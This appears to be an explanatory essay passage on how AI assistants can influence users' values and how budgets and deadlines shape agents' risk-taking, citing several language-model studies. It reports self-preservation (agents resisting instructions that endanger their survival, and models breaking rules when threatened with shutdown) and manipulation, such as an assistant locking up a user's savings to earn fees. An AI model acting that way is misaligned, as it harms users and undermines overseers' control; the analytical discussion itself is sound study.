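Carroll and colleagues suggest, as one option, letting the system act only if every reward function the person might have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. For Tom, doing nothing means leaving the $10,000 in the account. The fund fails this test because his earlier self values it at $9,000. If it paid $19,000 in the good case instead of $16,000, his earlier self would value it at about $10,109, and both selves would accept it. The rule is safe, but it lets the cautious Tom permanently block gambles that only the new Tom likes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in some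 settings it would prevent the system from doing anything.

Another objective counts the values that the person would have had without the system. A taste for risk that Tom picked up from friends would count, while one he picked up from the app's notifications would not. This seems closer to how most people would judge the case, but someone has to estimate what Tom would have been like without the app. People's values can also change for the worse without the system's influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence on Bob seem desirable, so the mathematics alone can't determine which changes are legitimate.

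### Changing deadlines without changing values

Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone's reward function if that function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An assistant can change how much risk a person takes without influencing her in this sense. Suppose it took a round away from the target-game player who is 2 points short with two rounds left. She should then switch to gambling, and her chance of winning would fall from 1 to 0.5, although she still wants the same prize. A brokerage's assistant that earned a fee on each trade could do something similar to Tom by locking up his savings just before a large bill was due.

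The definition treats some similar actions differently because the part of the model that represents the person's mind includes her beliefs as well as her preferences. For example, falsely telling Ruth that the quarter ends on Thursday could count as influence, while persuading her firm to end it on Thursday would not necessarily count.

The rule that compares every action with doing nothing would rule out stealing the round, because the player, by their own values, prefers a certain prize to a 0.5 chance of it. It would still let an assistant ask the landlord for more time. A designer who wants to prevent manipulation should therefore check how an assistant affects people's options as well as their values.

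### An assistant with a budget of its own

An AI agent may also have limited resources, such as money to trade with or a user's patience, and have to stop when they run out. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse agents that maximize their total reward but must stop when their budget reaches zero. Such an agent can't lose more than it has. With a budget *b*, a reward *R* therefore counts for it as

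max(−*b*, *R*).

In the main example, the budget is a user's accumulated satisfaction, and she ends the conversation if her satisfaction runs out. The agent can ask her for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extremely detailed one. The table shows the average reward for each action with one round left.

| What the agent does | Possible results | Average with full losses | Average with losses capped at 10 |
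|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for more detail | Always neutral (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a moderate answer | 90% satisfied (10), 10% dissatisfied (−20) | 7 | 8 |
| Gives an extreme answer | 95% satisfied (10), 5% very dissatisfied (−100) | 4.5 | 9 |

The extreme answer is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 when losses count in full. An agent with a budget of 10 can lose only 10, so the answer is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 to that agent and becomes its best choice.

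With more rounds to come, an agent that runs out of budget also loses its future rewards. The value of an action is its capped reward plus the future rewards the agent can expect if it survives. The cap makes risky actions more attractive, but the chance of losing future rewards makes them less so. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest average reward, and that the budget needed for this shrinks as the end approaches. With a small budget, the agent tends to take risks when few rounds remain and play safe when many do, like the foragers that can starve at any moment.

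In the example, an agent with a small budget abandons the risky action only once the horizon passes a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. The safe action, asking for detail, adds only 1 to the budget each time, so an agent with 10 needs 11 rounds before it could survive a dissatisfied user. That is worthwhile only in a long conversation. An auditor who saw the agent give extreme answers in short conversations and keep asking questions in long ones might think its goals had changed, although its reward function was the same in both.

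### When the agent and the person disagree

The agent's cap doesn't protect the user. If a very bad answer leads her to make a serious mistake, she bears the whole loss after the conversation has ended. She would be better off with the moderate answer, worth 7 to her, than with the extreme one, worth 4.5.

Penalizing the bad outcome more heavily has no effect. If the designer changes −100 to −1,000, an agent with a budget of 10 still loses only 10, and the extreme answer is still worth 9 to it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to reward outcomes that the risky action can't produce. Here that means the neutral outcome, which the agent gets by asking for more detail. A bonus of more than 8 for that outcome would make asking the best choice with one round left.

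That prevents the disaster, but the user gets a question worth 1 to her instead of an answer worth 7. Rewarding the agent for satisfying her doesn't help, because the extreme answer satisfies her more often than the moderate one does. The designer could get the moderate answer by rewarding the agent for leaving her dissatisfied, since only the moderate answer does that, but it would be strange to teach an assistant to dissatisfy its user.

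Changing the cap seems more promising where the designer can do it. The designer could raise the agent's budget above 50, since an agent with that budget prefers the moderate answer when one round is left. In training, the designer could also count the full loss against the agent before ending the conversation. The designer can do neither if the cap comes from outside, as when a trading account is empty.

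An assistant's horizon can also be too short. Tom may care about his savings for the next thirty years, while his assistant's training rewards results at the end of each month. The assistant then has a deadline of its own, and may take risks near it that he wouldn't. A longer horizon makes an agent more cautious. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the extra time needed grows with the value at stake, and that it is much longer when the safe and risky actions differ only slightly in their chances of survival.

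An assistant's own gambles can also distort what later systems learn about people. If Tom's account history includes risky trades that his assistant made to meet a month-end deadline, a new system might conclude that Tom likes risk in the last week of the month.

### Do language models behave this way?

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 on a game. The player starts with $1 and has three rounds. In each round, the player chooses between a silver coin, which pays $1 for certain, and a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal chance. The game ends if the money runs out.

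The gold coin is the better first choice, even though it is worth nothing on average. By backward induction, a player who starts with silver can expect to finish with $6.50. A player who starts with gold is out of the game half the time. The other half, she has $11 and can expect to finish with $13.75, so starting with gold is worth $6.875. With ten rounds, silver is the better first choice, because choosing it every time guarantees her $11, while starting with gold is worth only $10.

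Three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before they answer, chose silver in both. The reasoning models also chose silver in the three-round game when the prompt asked for a quick, intuitive answer, so their risk-taking seems to have come from working out the rules. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration rather than a statistical test, and much stronger models have since replaced all five.

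In a poker experiment, most newer models became more cautious when they had fewer chips. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100 while the other players kept theirs. Most of the six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 entered almost as many but raised less often when it had 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Rong and colleagues saw no general "last-stand" gambling.

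This doesn't contradict the theory. The models' instructions didn't include a target or the number of hands remaining, and an agent with few chips and no known deadline has good reason to be careful. A better test would vary the number of hands left, tell the models that number, and keep their chip counts the same.

Too much caution can also conflict with an assistant's instructions. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents were told to fetch treasure from the north. They complied less reliably when doing so endangered their survival, and they hesitated at the edge of a poison zone. Threats can lead to misconduct too, which is different from choosing options with more variable outcomes. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that models may break the rules when a scenario threatens them with dismissal or shutdown.

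An agent can respond sensibly to a deadline or a budget only if it knows how much is left. In *BAGEN* (2026), five frontier models were too optimistic when they estimated what they would still need for a task, and they recognized late that they were going to fail. *AgentTime* (2026) notes that agents misjudge time even when they have timestamps. An agent with these faults might avoid risks for too long and then have only options that are unlikely to succeed.

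The wording of a deadline also matters. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents coped well with a limit on the number of turns but badly with a limit in seconds stated only once. Repeated reminders that time was short, with no figures, led to more deals than a countdown did. Such an agent may be reacting more to the tone of the message than to the time left, so a change in its behaviour near a deadline isn't good evidence that it has worked out a better plan.

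Running a business combines these difficulties. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents managed the finances of a simulated firm that could fail. The firm survived to the end in only 16 percent of their attempts, while both human experts kept it going every time. Results varied widely between models, with the best agent succeeding in 80 percent of its attempts, and newer models may do much better.

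An assistant can also create its own shortfall by setting itself a goal. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), six older and mostly small models chose in each round between stopping and three gambles, all of which lost money on average. When the prompt asked the models to set their own profit goal, they went bankrupt in about 36 percent of games instead of 19 percent. They also picked the most variable gamble in 38 to 42 percent of their choices, up from 26 to 32 percent, although it had the same expected loss as the least variable one. Telling the models simply to maximize their money had no such effect.

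A player who must reach a target and has only losing bets may do well to choose those with more variable payoffs, so part of the change could be a sensible response to having a target. But a player should also stop on reaching the target. When prompted for a target, the models raised it during play in nearly half of the games, compared with 11 to 17 percent when they weren't. If Tom's assistant needs a target, it would be safer for Tom to set it and for the software to stop the assistant from raising it.
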